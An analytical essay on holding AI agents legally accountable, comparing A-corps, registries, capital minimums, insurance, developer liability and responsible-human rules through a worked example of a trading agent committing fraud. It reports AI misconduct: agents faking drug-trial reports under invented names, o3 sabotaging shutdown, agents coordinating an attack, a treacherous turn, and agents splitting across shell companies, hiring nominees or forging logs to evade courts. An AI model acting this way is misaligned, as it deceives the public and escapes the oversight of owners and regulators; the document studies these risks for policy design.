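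Owners who hire someone else to run the agent have the most to gain from not monitoring it. Suppose the investor hired a management company with $10,000 in assets to choose, instruct and watch the agent. The duty to supervise would fall mainly on that company, which couldn't pay the damages. The shareholders could argue that the investor was careless in hiring the company, but if it had a respectable website and a clean record, she might be safer never asking what it did.

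## Do wrappers make AI agents easier or harder to hold to account?

Every argument for holding the people behind a wrapper responsible assumes that the victims know whose agent harmed them. The drug maker's shareholders saw only false reports under dozens of invented names. Supporters of wrappers believe that a company designed for AI agents would help investigators find a human owner and give the agent something to lose. Opponents believe that software could use companies to evade the law in ways that people cannot.

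### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in 2030 in which someone lets an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new setup has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the change.

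Holding AI agents to account involves two separate problems. "Thin" identity means connecting each AI action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity means picking out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that a penalty can change how it behaves.

The attack on Hugging Face raised questions of both thin and thick identity. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports that investigators found about 1,200 agents using an unauthorized message board, though only about 700 took part in the attack. Once people knew where to look, they could easily establish thin identity, or who was running the agents, because it was OpenAI. Thick identity, or which agents counted as separate, was harder to establish. OpenAI's own review described agents adopting one another's goals, so it is unclear whether a penalty should have applied to 700 agents or to one.

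Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because owners can't watch everything. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage under a legal system that can punish only Wal-Mart. The company would have to watch every employee constantly, while the employee could prevent the murders at no cost by not committing them. The investor faces a similar problem, since even $46,100 of oversight left a 1 percent chance of fraud. Her agent's behavior is plausible. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade shares learned to inflate a price and then sell, although nobody had asked them to.

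A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Suppose Betty commits crimes and the police always arrest her identical twin, Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her. If the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the police must punish both, because Anna will willingly confess while Betty keeps the money.

Arbel and colleagues point to experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them no other copy existed. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, though a model's response to a change in wording is weak evidence of its goals.

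### Keys, certificates and a registry

Arbel and colleagues' answer to both problems is the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. For the investor, it would work like this:

1. She forms the A-corp, and a public registry records her as its owner. Her agent becomes the manager and receives a private key, a secret code that lets it sign in the A-corp's name.
2. The manager gives other agents tokens with limited powers. One may read market news but spend nothing, while another may place trades of up to $10,000.
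3. Before accepting an order, the broker's computer checks the signature against the registry, much as a web browser checks that a bank's site is genuine. An order above the agent's limit fails the check.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the signature from the token to the manager's key, and from there to the investor.

Companies sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. An A-corp couldn't use this defense, because the law wouldn't recognize any AI inside it as a separate actor.

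The scheme works less well for actions that nobody signs. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, an A-corp has legally "done nothing". That rule works for contracts, since a broker can refuse an unsigned order, but poorly for fraud. The investor's agent would have signed its bet against the drug maker and left the false posts unsigned. Investigators could identify who profited, yet the A-corp could argue that it had never legally posted anything. A court would need the power to accept other proof, such as server records.

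Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to show their credentials and businesses and platforms to check them. But they would add no new checks for humans who act for themselves, so an agent could avoid the requirement by passing as human, as happened with the dozens of invented names.

### How property might produce a stable agent

The registry deals with thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the "resource constraint thesis", as *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a summary of their proposal, calls it. Like Kurki, they argue that a court can deter an AI by threatening to take the money and computing power it needs, both of which the A-corp would hold.

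The same dependence would make a manager careful about sharing power. Suppose two copies of one model are told to book a flight for the same traveler, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key and shares it, the other copy may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen, and the law would treat that purchase as the A-corp's own. The Istanbul copy would therefore start by letting the other copy compare taxi prices, and give it more power only as trust grew. Over time, the agents with the most power in an A-corp would be those that share its manager's goals.

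Managers will misjudge some agents, but Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that make bad choices to fail. An A-corp that gives control to agents with conflicting goals would waste its money, lose its computing power and stop operating, so the surviving A-corps would be those whose parts work toward the same ends. Because the law would deal only with the A-corp, nobody would need to decide how many AIs are inside it.

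The argument has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know what an AI is thinking. However, selection favors companies that keep their resources, and a well-organized fraudulent company can do that for a long time. Selection therefore produces law-abiding agents only if courts already catch and penalize enough of the agents that break the law.

Selection may also be expensive for the victims. Suppose owners form 1,000 A-corps with $250,000 each, 200 of them are badly organized, and one in ten of those commits a $2 million fraud before it fails. Selection would remove the bad A-corps, but only after 20 frauds had left victims with $35 million in uncovered losses.

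Owners can weaken the mechanism too, because the agent has something to lose only while the money stays in the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take everything out and wind up the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AIs a kind of salary, by letting them spend some of its money on their own goals. An owner might do this if it raised her profits, but she has no reason to do it merely to protect strangers.

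### Why keep limited liability?

One of the two reasons Arbel and colleagues give for protecting A-corp owners is that making people pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't deter anything. That is a good reason to excuse careful owners, but a liability cap also protects careless ones. Arbel and colleagues expect veil piercing and negligence law to reach many careless owners, but those doctrines work unevenly, especially when the victims have lost only money.

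The other reason for limited liability is that it would attract owners to a form that records their names. The investor can already get limited liability from an ordinary LLC, in many states without disclosing that she owns it, so the A-corp would have to offer it just to compete. This reason would disappear if the law made A-corps compulsory. Arbel and colleagues say they are "not dogmatists" on the point and could accept unlimited liability if experience supported it.

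*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration defines its legal attributes and brings legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive and veil piercing as the backstop. Full registration requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay claims up to a fixed amount. It also requires a Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and computers can read, for settling disputes.

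A bond could help the drug maker's shareholders more than knowing the investor's name. If her agent had carried a $1 million bond that covered strangers' losses, the shareholders would have collected $1.25 million, or 62.5 cents on the dollar instead of 12.5. The bond's issuer would also have had a reason to examine the agent first.

Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and insurance to attract more registrations, in a cycle that needs no government mandate. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration will fall short. They also object to building the registry on a blockchain, as Werbach proposes. They consider the technology a poor fit because the designers of blockchains wanted to avoid both governments and real names.

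### Companies with nobody to imprison

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that giving legal personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Hoel predicts in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) that people, companies and AIs will soon push for AI systems to be given legal personhood.

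The warning about machine corporations, or M-corps, applies even where AI has no legal personhood. An M-corp is an ordinary company that AI runs with no responsible human in control, so state bans on AI personhood would not stop it. Markovic summarizes the problem as an entity with no person to imprison. At worst, an M-corp that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution.

An A-corp has an identified owner, but this may not answer the objection, because owning a company is different from deciding what it does. If the investor never looked at her agent's work, a prosecutor could identify her but would still have no human who intended the fraud. Hoel and Aguirre want someone with real control, so they might consider her A-corp an M-corp despite its identified owner. A human representative doesn't necessarily solve this either, since the one in Argentina's bill may only carry out what the management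 decides.

Proving intent would be hard in any case. Hoel and Aguirre expect the evidence to be in millions or even billions of records of an AI's reasoning, some of it perhaps in a form that people can't read. An A-corp's signatures would show which agent had permission to place a trade, but not why the agent placed it. Delaware's proposed presumption that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts would make part of that search unnecessary.

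### When is losing money enough?

Hoel and Aguirre argue that an M-corp can break a rule whenever it expects to gain more than it will pay in fines. A human manager would also weigh the risk of prison. Arbel and colleagues would reply that losing its resources is as serious for an agent as prison is for a person. Whether this reply works depends on how much the company owns and how much of that a court can seize.

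In the earlier example, an agent could add $400,000 to its company's $250,000 through fraud. If a court had a 20 percent chance of detecting the fraud and taking all the company's money, the agent would commit it, because the company would be $270,000 better off on average. A human who owned and managed the company would also risk prison, and would refrain if prison seemed at least as bad as losing $1.35 million, as a long sentence probably would.

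Fraud would become a bad bet for the agent if the company started with more than $1.6 million. But that assumes the court can seize everything, and the required amount rises quickly if the agent can hide money:

| Share of the company's money a court can seize | Starting assets needed to deter the fraud |
|---|---|
| All of it | $1.6 million |
| Half | $3.6 million |
| One-tenth | $19.6 million |

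Hoel and Aguirre are therefore right about thinly funded companies, and Arbel and colleagues could be right about rich ones whose assets a court can reach. The dispute about fines depends on whether AI-run companies can move their assets beyond a court's reach.

### Copies and sister companies

Hoel and Aguirre think wrappers can make AI agents harder to hold to account. In a scenario that Markovic recounts, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files many court challenges at once, moves any money the regulators might reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold it. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many fake identities to overwhelm a computer network, though each M-corp is a real company with a right to sue.

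A regulator that could close 200 companies a year would need 15 years to close a group of 3,000, even if none reopened. *Human Indignity* (2018) described an even simpler method, in which a company could create a second company to carry out an illegal plan, and the second would then cease to exist, leaving nothing that leads back to the first.

The scenario slightly underestimates the scrutiny in the Marshall Islands, where one company is the registered agent for every DAO and should notice thousands of related applications. But nobody knows how carefully anyone would check that a human was in control.

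A-corps would make some of this harder. Every transfer would carry a signature, so creditors could trace money that an A-corp had moved to avoid paying them. The state could presumably also strike an A-corp's key from the registry. Brokers and banks would then reject its orders within seconds, even while its lawsuits continued. If the investor owned 3,000 A-corps, the registry would show it.

The registry would be less useful if 3,000 strangers each took $500 to pose as owners. That would cost the group $1.5 million, which a profitable fraud could cover. Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from selling their names like this. This problem is equally serious for the A-corp, since thin identity leads only to whoever the registry lists.

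Arbel and colleagues also argue that the need for computing power limits copying. A stored copy of a model can't do anything until it runs, which takes computing power that the original must pay for with some of its own money. If most suppliers dealt only with registered A-corps, an unregistered copy would struggle to buy any.

This answer is convincing for an agent that wants to achieve its goal *itself*. It is weaker for one that only wants the goal achieved, since money spent on a copy with the same goal isn't wasted. Such an agent could split its work among ten A-corps with $25,000 each. A lawsuit against one would reach a tenth of the money, and the other nine would continue the agent's plans. Zucca showed that splitting a business protects its owner, and here it would also protect the agent.

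The A-corp's design creates this problem. Thick identity works only if one set of goals stays in one company, but limited liability gives an agent a reason to spread the same goals across many. Arbel and colleagues expect fees and internal friction to discourage this, and observe that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But William Carlton split his taxi business among ten companies, and an AI would face less friction.

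### Choosing where to register

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argued that no single government could fix this, because governments compete for the fees that companies pay to register. Most legal scholars had approved of the competition, assuming that it affected only relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers, who had all chosen to take part. LoPucki objected that company law also decides who can run a company, what the public can learn about it and how well governments can police it. Companies that prefer no regulation can pick their regulator, so in LoPucki's view the competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all".

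A company can also move its legal home quickly, and US states often can't tell who controls the companies they register. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and death or capture would not deter them. In one imagined example, such a company hides behind an anonymous LLC, matches human assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. An algorithm controlling a company could also use the company's rights, including privacy and protection against unreasonable searches, to resist an investigation.

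Federal law hasn't removed the secrecy around who owns a company. Arbel and colleagues note that companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from reporting their owners to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau.

Delaware's proposal can support either side of this argument. An article in Fortune (2026) says the state is well placed to "lead the way" in giving AI a legal form. LoPucki's theory predicts that a state will want to lead and will face pressure to relax its rules once others follow. The draft is stricter than ordinary LLC law, so the predicted loosening hasn't happened there yet. A better test would be whether Delaware kept the capital minimum and the inspection powers after another state offered a cheaper alternative.

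Arbel and colleagues reply that authorities can enforce rules at places other than the company registry. If American banks, markets and data centers had to reject agents without valid credentials, registering abroad wouldn't help an agent that needed to use one of these institutions. This is the best answer to LoPucki, because a large market can set conditions for companies formed anywhere. But it would require new legislation, and Hoel and Aguirre say they haven't settled how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting another's companies.

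### Agents that wait until they are strong

Some AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do as it likes. A-corps could make this worse by helping an AI accumulate money. Arbel and colleagues answer that the money would at least be visible, so courts could confiscate it and dissolve a misbehaving A-corp. That helps if the agent misbehaves early, but an agent making a treacherous turn, by definition, waits until it thinks the authorities can no longer stop it.

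Their better answer is that A-corps also offer AI agents rewards. In a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, *44*), Salib explains that AI companies shut down or retrain a misaligned AI when they find one, so under current law such an AI has little to gain by cooperating. An agent with a legal way to build up resources would have more reason to stay within the law.

Suppose a successful theft is worth $20 million to an agent, and failure would leave it with nothing. If the agent has nothing to gain by obeying the law, it will attempt the theft at almost any odds. If obeying the law is worth $2 million to it, it will wait until its chance of success exceeds 10 percent. The reward could delay a theft for a long time, but an agent that kept getting more capable would eventually pass that threshold, and more money might help it reach it sooner. The $2 million also deters theft only if the agent can spend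 it on its own goals, but an A-corp's profits belong to a human.

Arbel and colleagues also expect other A-corps to help stop a rogue one, because A-corps profit from an orderly market. This would work best if they ran on different models with different weaknesses. If they shared a model, the others might join the theft instead of stopping it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had adopted one another's goals, which suggests that A-corps might do the same, although those agents, unlike A-corps, had no property to protect.

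### Agents that nobody owns

An owner is the link between an A-corp and the law, so agents without owners are the hardest to hold to account. Someone could run an agent on servers rented from many independent operators, let it pay them in cryptocurrency, and lock its digital wallet so that even the person who launched it couldn't open it. No single operator could then stop the agent, because it could move to another operator's servers. Lopez's imaginary agent Lucy works much like this.

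An A-corp alone would not bring such an agent within the law, because every A-corp must have a human owner and the agent would have to find someone willing to be one. Bayern's zero-member LLC could hold the agent's money without an owner, and the agent's victims could then sue the LLC. But someone would have to form the LLC first, and the agent would have to keep its money there.

An AI agent might register as a company voluntarily if that made business cheaper. Suppose an agent has $250,000 and pays $7,000 a month for servers, while a supplier that deals only with registered companies charges $5,000. Registering would save the agent $2,000 a month but expose its $250,000 to lawsuits. An honest agent with a one-in-1,000 chance each month of losing that money in court would expect to lose $250 a month, so it would register. An agent planning frauds, with a 5 percent chance each month, would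 expect to lose $12,500 a month, so it would not.

Voluntary wrappers would mainly attract the agents that victims have least reason to sue. They would still have some value, because a missing certificate would become a warning sign, and a careful broker could refuse uncertified agents.

Strangers can't refuse anyone, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in explaining why they would eventually make registration compulsory. They add that some agents will present false credentials, some customers want anonymity because they are buying something illegal, and others would rather not ask. Even a compulsory system would leave some agents out:

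| Agent | If registration is voluntary | If registration is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Has an owner who cooperates | Registers, though victims could already sue the owner | Registers |
| Has an owner who wants to stay hidden | Probably stays out | Registers if it needs a bank, broker or data center that checks |
| Has no owner but needs ordinary businesses | Stays out unless a human agrees to own it | Loses access to those businesses unless a human agrees to own it |
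| Has no owner and deals only with suppliers who don't ask | Stays out | Stays out |

For agents like those in the bottom row, authorities would have to go after the server operators, the people who exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, or whoever launched the agent. Hoel and Aguirre's demand for a human in control is also a rule about companies, so it would not reach these agents either. Both proposals would shrink the legitimate market open to an ownerless agent without shutting it down.

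### What would settle the dispute?

Most of the claims on both sides are predictions. Nobody has built the registry that A-corps need, so nobody has been able to test whether an A-corp would organize itself into a coherent agent. Hoel and Aguirre's swarm of companies is a scenario, and LoPucki's claim about crime was a forecast. People do use anonymous companies to launder money, but that doesn't show that software would do it better than people.

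The A-corp's supporters have some evidence that AIs respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. Because it tests whether a model takes account of a penalty in a made-up situation, it can't show that an agent with real money would obey the law when it had a good chance of escaping the penalty.

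| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with property take care to keep it | Agents that manage more money break fewer rules, under the same instructions | Agents break rules equally often whatever they stand to lose |
| Selection produces coherent companies | AI managers limit the powers of unreliable agents without anyone telling them to | Companies with conflicting agents survive because owners keep adding money |
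| AI-run companies escape by copying themselves | The same agents reappear under new names after a court closes their company | Courts recover most of the money that agents move to sister companies |
| Governments compete to relax the rules | AI-run companies gather wherever the rules are weakest | Strict places keep their companies because banks and customers insist on it |
| Insurance makes registration spread by itself | Registrations rise in places that don't require them | Only agents with little risk register |

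Delaware's Secretary of State could use the state's sandbox to test the resource argument, which holds that agents respond to what they stand to lose. The office could require similar companies to hold different, randomly assigned amounts of capital, then compare how often their agents broke rules. A clear difference would be the first direct evidence for the argument. No difference would suggest that the agents ignored what they stood to lose and that only their owners' incentives mattered.

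The trial would provide much less evidence about ownerless agents, which couldn't apply, or about a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave. Each test would last at most two years, and the agents would have to record everything they did, so an agent waiting for such an opportunity would have good reason to behave well during the test.

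## Which conditions would give owners and developers reason to keep overseeing?

The investor spends only $4,500 a year on oversight because a fraud by her agent costs her at most $250,000. In the earlier model, her spending depends only on that maximum loss, and she spends nothing if it is $200,000 or less. A safeguard can therefore compensate the drug maker's shareholders in full without leading her to supervise the agent any more than before.

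### Minimum capital

The simplest remedy is to make the investor put in more money. If the law required $1 million, the chance of fraud would fall from 8 to 2 percent, and the shareholders could collect half of what they lost.

The money has to be hers, though. Suppose she put in $250,000 and the LLC borrowed the other $750,000 from a broker that took the account as collateral. She would still lose only $250,000, and the broker would collect before the shareholders. The Delaware General Assembly's draft blocks this by requiring an AIC's assets to exceed its debts by the minimum amount.

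The money also has to stay in the company. The draft bars payouts that would leave an AIC short of capital, but the agent may decide on a payout itself, and a member has to return the excess only if the member knew that the payout broke the rule. A member who never reads the accounts is therefore less likely to have to return the money than one who does, though she might still have to make up the missing capital under a separate duty in the draft.

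In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers capital rules for agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or company. Two of Pearson's warnings also apply to the investor's LLC. The first is that capital rules cover the risks that appear on a balance sheet, which can leave out a great deal, as the derivatives losses of 2008 showed. The second is that a very high capital requirement works like a tax and pushes business toward places with lower requirements.

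A flat $1 million capital requirement might make sense for an agent that can trade and post online, but it could force a shop like Luna's to close. A regulator could instead set the amount according to what the agent has permission to do. The investor would then need less capital if she blocked her agent from posting, which would give her a reason to block it.

### Insurance that pays strangers

A law could also require insurance for whatever the LLC can't pay, $1.75 million in the example. The effect on oversight depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

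If every owner paid the same premium and the chance of fraud were 8 percent, the insurer would have to charge each owner $140,000 a year to break even. The shareholders would recover all their losses, and an investor who expected her agent to earn $50,000 would not go ahead. But an owner who did go ahead would pay $140,000 however well she supervised the agent, so she would still spend $4,500 on supervision.

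Now suppose the insurer can see what she spends on oversight and sets her premium accordingly. Spending another $41,600, for a total of $46,100, would cut her premium by $122,500, to $17,500. She would therefore take full care, even though no lawsuit could cost her more than $250,000.

Bad insurance could make her less careful. If a policy covered the full $2 million and charged everybody the same price, a fraud would cost her nothing, so she would have no financial reason to spend money preventing it.

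Texas tried something close to the risk-based version with a 2001 law that required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers looked at each driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded. If small drillers had been counting on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents, they would have to change the most.

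After the law, small drillers produced less and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, but Boomhower argues that its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits, which partly answers the complaint that such rules only drive out small firms. The results are good evidence that compulsory insurance can prevent harm as well as pay for it.

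Agents will be harder to insure than wells. An insurer can use a driller's ten-year record to help assess its next well, but an agent's record is less useful because its owner can replace the underlying model in an afternoon. Insurers will probably do best with precautions they can easily check, such as a setting that stops the agent from posting online. They will find it harder to verify that someone reads the logs carefully each week.

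Policies may also exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Under Delaware's draft, a court would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its false reports. That presumption would help the shareholders win but might also give the insurer a reason not to pay. A compulsory policy would have to cover an agent's deliberate acts, at least when the owner didn't order them. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it, and the clause granting that permission concerns liability connected with being a member.

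Insurance can't replace liability. California's working group on frontier models suggested in a draft report that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that insurance "likely will not work without liability". A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If shareholders lose in court because their loss was purely financial, the policy pays nothing, so the insurer has no reason to care about false reports.

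The surety bond in Werbach's proposal differs usefully from insurance because a surety that pays a claim can normally demand the money back from whoever signed for the bond. If only the LLC signed for a $1 million bond, that right would be worthless after a big fraud. If the surety insisted that the investor sign too, it would have a personal guarantee that the shareholders never had a chance to ask for. The investor would then have $1.25 million at stake and would spend about $36,700 on oversight.

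### When every policy fails at once

Insurers are good at handling frauds that happen separately, but they would struggle if 1,000 LLCs all ran the same defective model, with a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that causes $2 billion of harm at once. Covering the harm that the LLCs couldn't pay for would cost an insurer an average of $17.5 million a year, or $17,500 per LLC.

But suppose the insurer has only $100 million. It can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $1 million a year, and it could profitably sell the policies for a little over $1,000 each. The insurer would be judgment-proof, like the LLCs it insures. Regulators normally make insurers hold more than this, although the solvency standard described earlier can leave out the rarest disasters.

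An insurer with enough money could fund the extra testing when the owners can't. Removing the defect was worth only $2,500 a year to each owner, but it would be worth $17.5 million to a single insurer that had sold all the policies, so that insurer would be willing to pay the developer $5 million for the testing. If twenty insurers shared the market equally, the testing would save each of them $875,000, and none would pay for it alone. They would have to act together, or refuse to cover any agent whose developer hadn't done the testing.

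### Treating sister companies as one

If the investor splits her $250,000 among ten LLCs, she spends nothing on oversight, because each fraud costs her only $25,000. Zucca proposes combining the liability of entities under common control, according to the abstract that Solum published. The shareholders could then collect from all ten LLCs, and she would again spend $4,500 on oversight.

That undoes the split but doesn't fix the original problem. It could have more effect on an owner with other companies. If the investor also controlled a profitable bakery worth $1 million and the rule included it, she would have $1.25 million at stake, the same as with the countersigned bond. The rule would need clear limits on which companies it covered, since few people would lend to a bakery that might be liable for a trading agent's debts.

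Companies in other industries already get around this kind of separate treatment. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes Remnant, a driller that arrived in the Permian Basin in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. They left 401 wells in New Mexico, more of them idle than pumping. Pooled liability would let whoever cleans up the wells claim against the sister companies too, if a court could establish who controlled those companies.

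Proof of common control is the weak point, because forming another company is so cheap. According to a passage quoted in *Human Indignity*, it can take as little as an hour and seventy dollars in some places. The investor could give each LLC a different owner on paper while the same agent ran them all. A pooling rule for AI should therefore count a shared agent as evidence of common control. A shared *model* would be a poor test, since thousands of unrelated owners may use the same one.

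### Making the developer pay

Zucca would also make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. The developer's share has to be large, as the earlier example of the shared defect showed. The developer's liability could also change how the investor behaves.

Suppose the developer owes whatever the owner's LLC can't pay. At an 8 percent chance of fraud, the developer would pay an average of $140,000 a year. If the owner spent $46,100 on oversight, the developer's average bill would fall to $17,500, but she would lose about $24,100 a year, even after counting the smaller risk to her own $250,000. The developer could pay her to be careful, which the shareholders had no way to do. With a $30,000 discount for taking the precautions, both she and the developer would be better off.

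The developer could also refuse customers who give a trading agent permission to post online. Either approach requires the developer to know what its customers are doing, and developers of models that anyone can download usually don't. Pearson also raises the problem of a model that somebody else has retrained or merged with another developer's model. In those cases the developer can still test more before release, but it can't offer anyone a discount or supervise them.

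Making developers pay for defects also has a drawback if nobody can say what counts as a defect. In the investor's case, for example, the instruction to make money may have been as much to blame as the model. If courts made developers pay for every shortfall, owners would have even less reason to write careful instructions, unless developers checked those instructions.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses harm so large that even the developer couldn't pay for it. He proposes strict liability and punitive damages, which are paid on top of the victim's compensation. New laws could require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and direct part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

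The punitive damages would apply in "near miss" cases, where a system causes harm that its developer can pay for, through a kind of failure that could also cause a disaster. Suppose a developer with $20 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $20 billion, so it counts the risk as $20 million a year. Suppose the same kind of failure also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. Adding $800 million in punitive damages to each accident would make the developer pay the missing $80 million a year on average, before any disaster happens.

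That would be eighty times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process, so a court might well reduce this one. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if a disaster is unlikely to be preceded by warning shots. A developer might also focus on preventing small accidents while leaving the disaster as likely as before. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes the proposal, one contributor agrees that this is a danger and suggests basing the damages heavily on how much reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is the right thing to measure, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well.

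Punitive damages would have no effect on the investor's LLC. Even if a court ordered it to pay $20 million, the shareholders would still collect $250,000.

### A human with real control

Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want a known person to control each company and answer for its conduct. The rule would apply wherever a company does business as well as where it is registered, so a company registered in the Marshall Islands that traded in the United States could not avoid it.

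The requirement changes behavior only if the named human has something to lose. Suppose the investor were personally liable whenever her agent committed fraud. She would take full care, and running the agent would cost her $66,100 a year in oversight and expected damages, compared with $24,500 behind the LLC. She could therefore gain by paying someone else up to $41,600 a year to be the responsible human.

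A retired bartender with $10,000 in savings might accept a far smaller fee. If the chance of fraud stayed at 8 percent, he would expect to lose $800 a year, so $5,000 would look generous to him. The shareholders would collect an extra $10,000, but nobody would supervise the agent any better.

The bartender would be a nominee director or something close to it, a person who holds an office but follows someone else's instructions. Companies can have honest reasons to use nominees, so banning them entirely would go too far. An agent could also hire a nominee without an owner's help. Pearson points out that an agent able to pay a person to buy hardware could pay a person to open an account, and then use that person as a legal and financial shield.

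The threat of prison would make the bartender charge more to serve as nominee. If he expected to go to prison whenever the agent committed fraud, and considered that as bad as losing $500,000, he would want at least $40,800 a year, which is almost everything the investor would save. He might also start reading the agent's logs, which is the point of the requirement. But fraud requires intent, and it is hard to prove that a nominee who understands nothing about the agent intended what it did.

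A better law would punish the pretense of control, which prosecutors could prove without showing what anyone knew about the fraud. An inspector could ask the bartender to change one of the agent's permissions and then shut the agent down. If he had no password and had to telephone the investor, he would not be in control. The law could also limit how many companies one person may answer for. Argentina's bill partly moves toward such a law by imposing unlimited liability on people who lend their names.

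Public records would help journalists and victims spot the same name behind hundreds of companies, but Europe's experience suggests that opening them will be slow. On September 25, 2026, the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 EU countries over rules on who may see registers of companies' real owners. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) explains that each country had missed a deadline for part of the rules or had failed to notify the Commission of its changes. Even a fully open register would list the bartender if the company had named him.

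### Registries, logs and a working off switch

In the model so far, the shareholders always find the LLC. If they found it only half the time, a fraud would cost the investor $125,000 on average, and she would spend nothing on oversight. A perfect registry would bring her spending back to $4,500. The registry would add much more oversight if a rule also made her liable for the whole $2 million, because it would then raise her spending from $32,200 to $46,100.

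Hoel and Aguirre back a national registry that gives each agent an ID, like a license plate, traceable to a human supervisor. Pearson cites the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's suggestion to borrow from maritime law, which treats a ship as suspect simply for having no nationality. Cloud companies and banks could likewise refuse any agent without proof of registration. Hoel and Aguirre also suggest that international anti-money-laundering standards could block companies with no human in control from using banks.

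Pearson also expects registration to catch mostly agents that were already fairly law-abiding, but thinks it would still raise the cost of operating elsewhere. Requiring capital at registration would also be a problem for an agent without an owner. Unless somebody lent it the money, it would have to earn the capital before it was allowed to do business.

Logs make the investor's carelessness easier to prove and let an insurer or developer check what she claims to be doing, but they don't increase what she can lose. Delaware's draft requires the agent to record its own actions, and an agent that would invent a drug trial could also write a false log. Records kept by the cloud company or the broker would be harder for it to falsify. Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and would make developers who build opaque agents bear more of the liability.

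An off switch can reduce the harm, but the LLC distorts the investor's incentive to build a good one. Suppose the $2 million of losses builds up evenly over four hours. An alarm that let her stop the agent after one hour would save the shareholders $1.5 million but save her nothing, because the remaining $500,000 loss would still wipe out her $250,000. She gains only if she can stop the agent in less than half an hour. Unless she faced more liability, a regulator would have to require the one-hour alarm.

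A drill would be better evidence that an owner can stop an agent than the sworn statement that Delaware's draft requires. An inspector could tell an investor at 3 a.m. that her agent was spreading rumors, then time how long she took to stop it and any copies or helpers it had started. The inspector should also check for open trades, since stopping an agent in the middle of a large trade can also cause losses.

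### The $250,000 LLC with each safeguard

The table adds one safeguard at a time to the investor's LLC. It assumes victims can always trace the LLC and win in court. The rows on developers leave out any improvements the developer makes to the model.

| Safeguard | She spends on oversight | Chance of fraud | Victims collect after a $2 million fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,500 | 8% | $250,000 |
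| Minimum capital of $1 million | $32,200 | 2% | $1 million |
| Insurance for the shortfall, one price for all | $4,500 | 8% | $2 million |
| Insurance for the shortfall, priced by her precautions | $46,100 | 1% | $2 million |
| $1 million bond that she countersigns | $36,700 | 1.6% | $1.25 million |
| Developer owes the shortfall but can't see her precautions | $4,500 | 8% | $2 million |
| Developer owes the shortfall and rewards full precautions | $46,100 | 1% | $2 million |
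| Responsible human with $10,000 | $4,500 | 8% | $260,000 |
| Personal liability whenever she is careless | $46,100 | 1% | $250,000 if she was careful |
| Registry and logs alone | $4,500 | 8% | $250,000 |

The table leaves out pooled liability because the investor starts with one LLC. If she had ten, pooling their liability would move her from nothing to what the first row shows.

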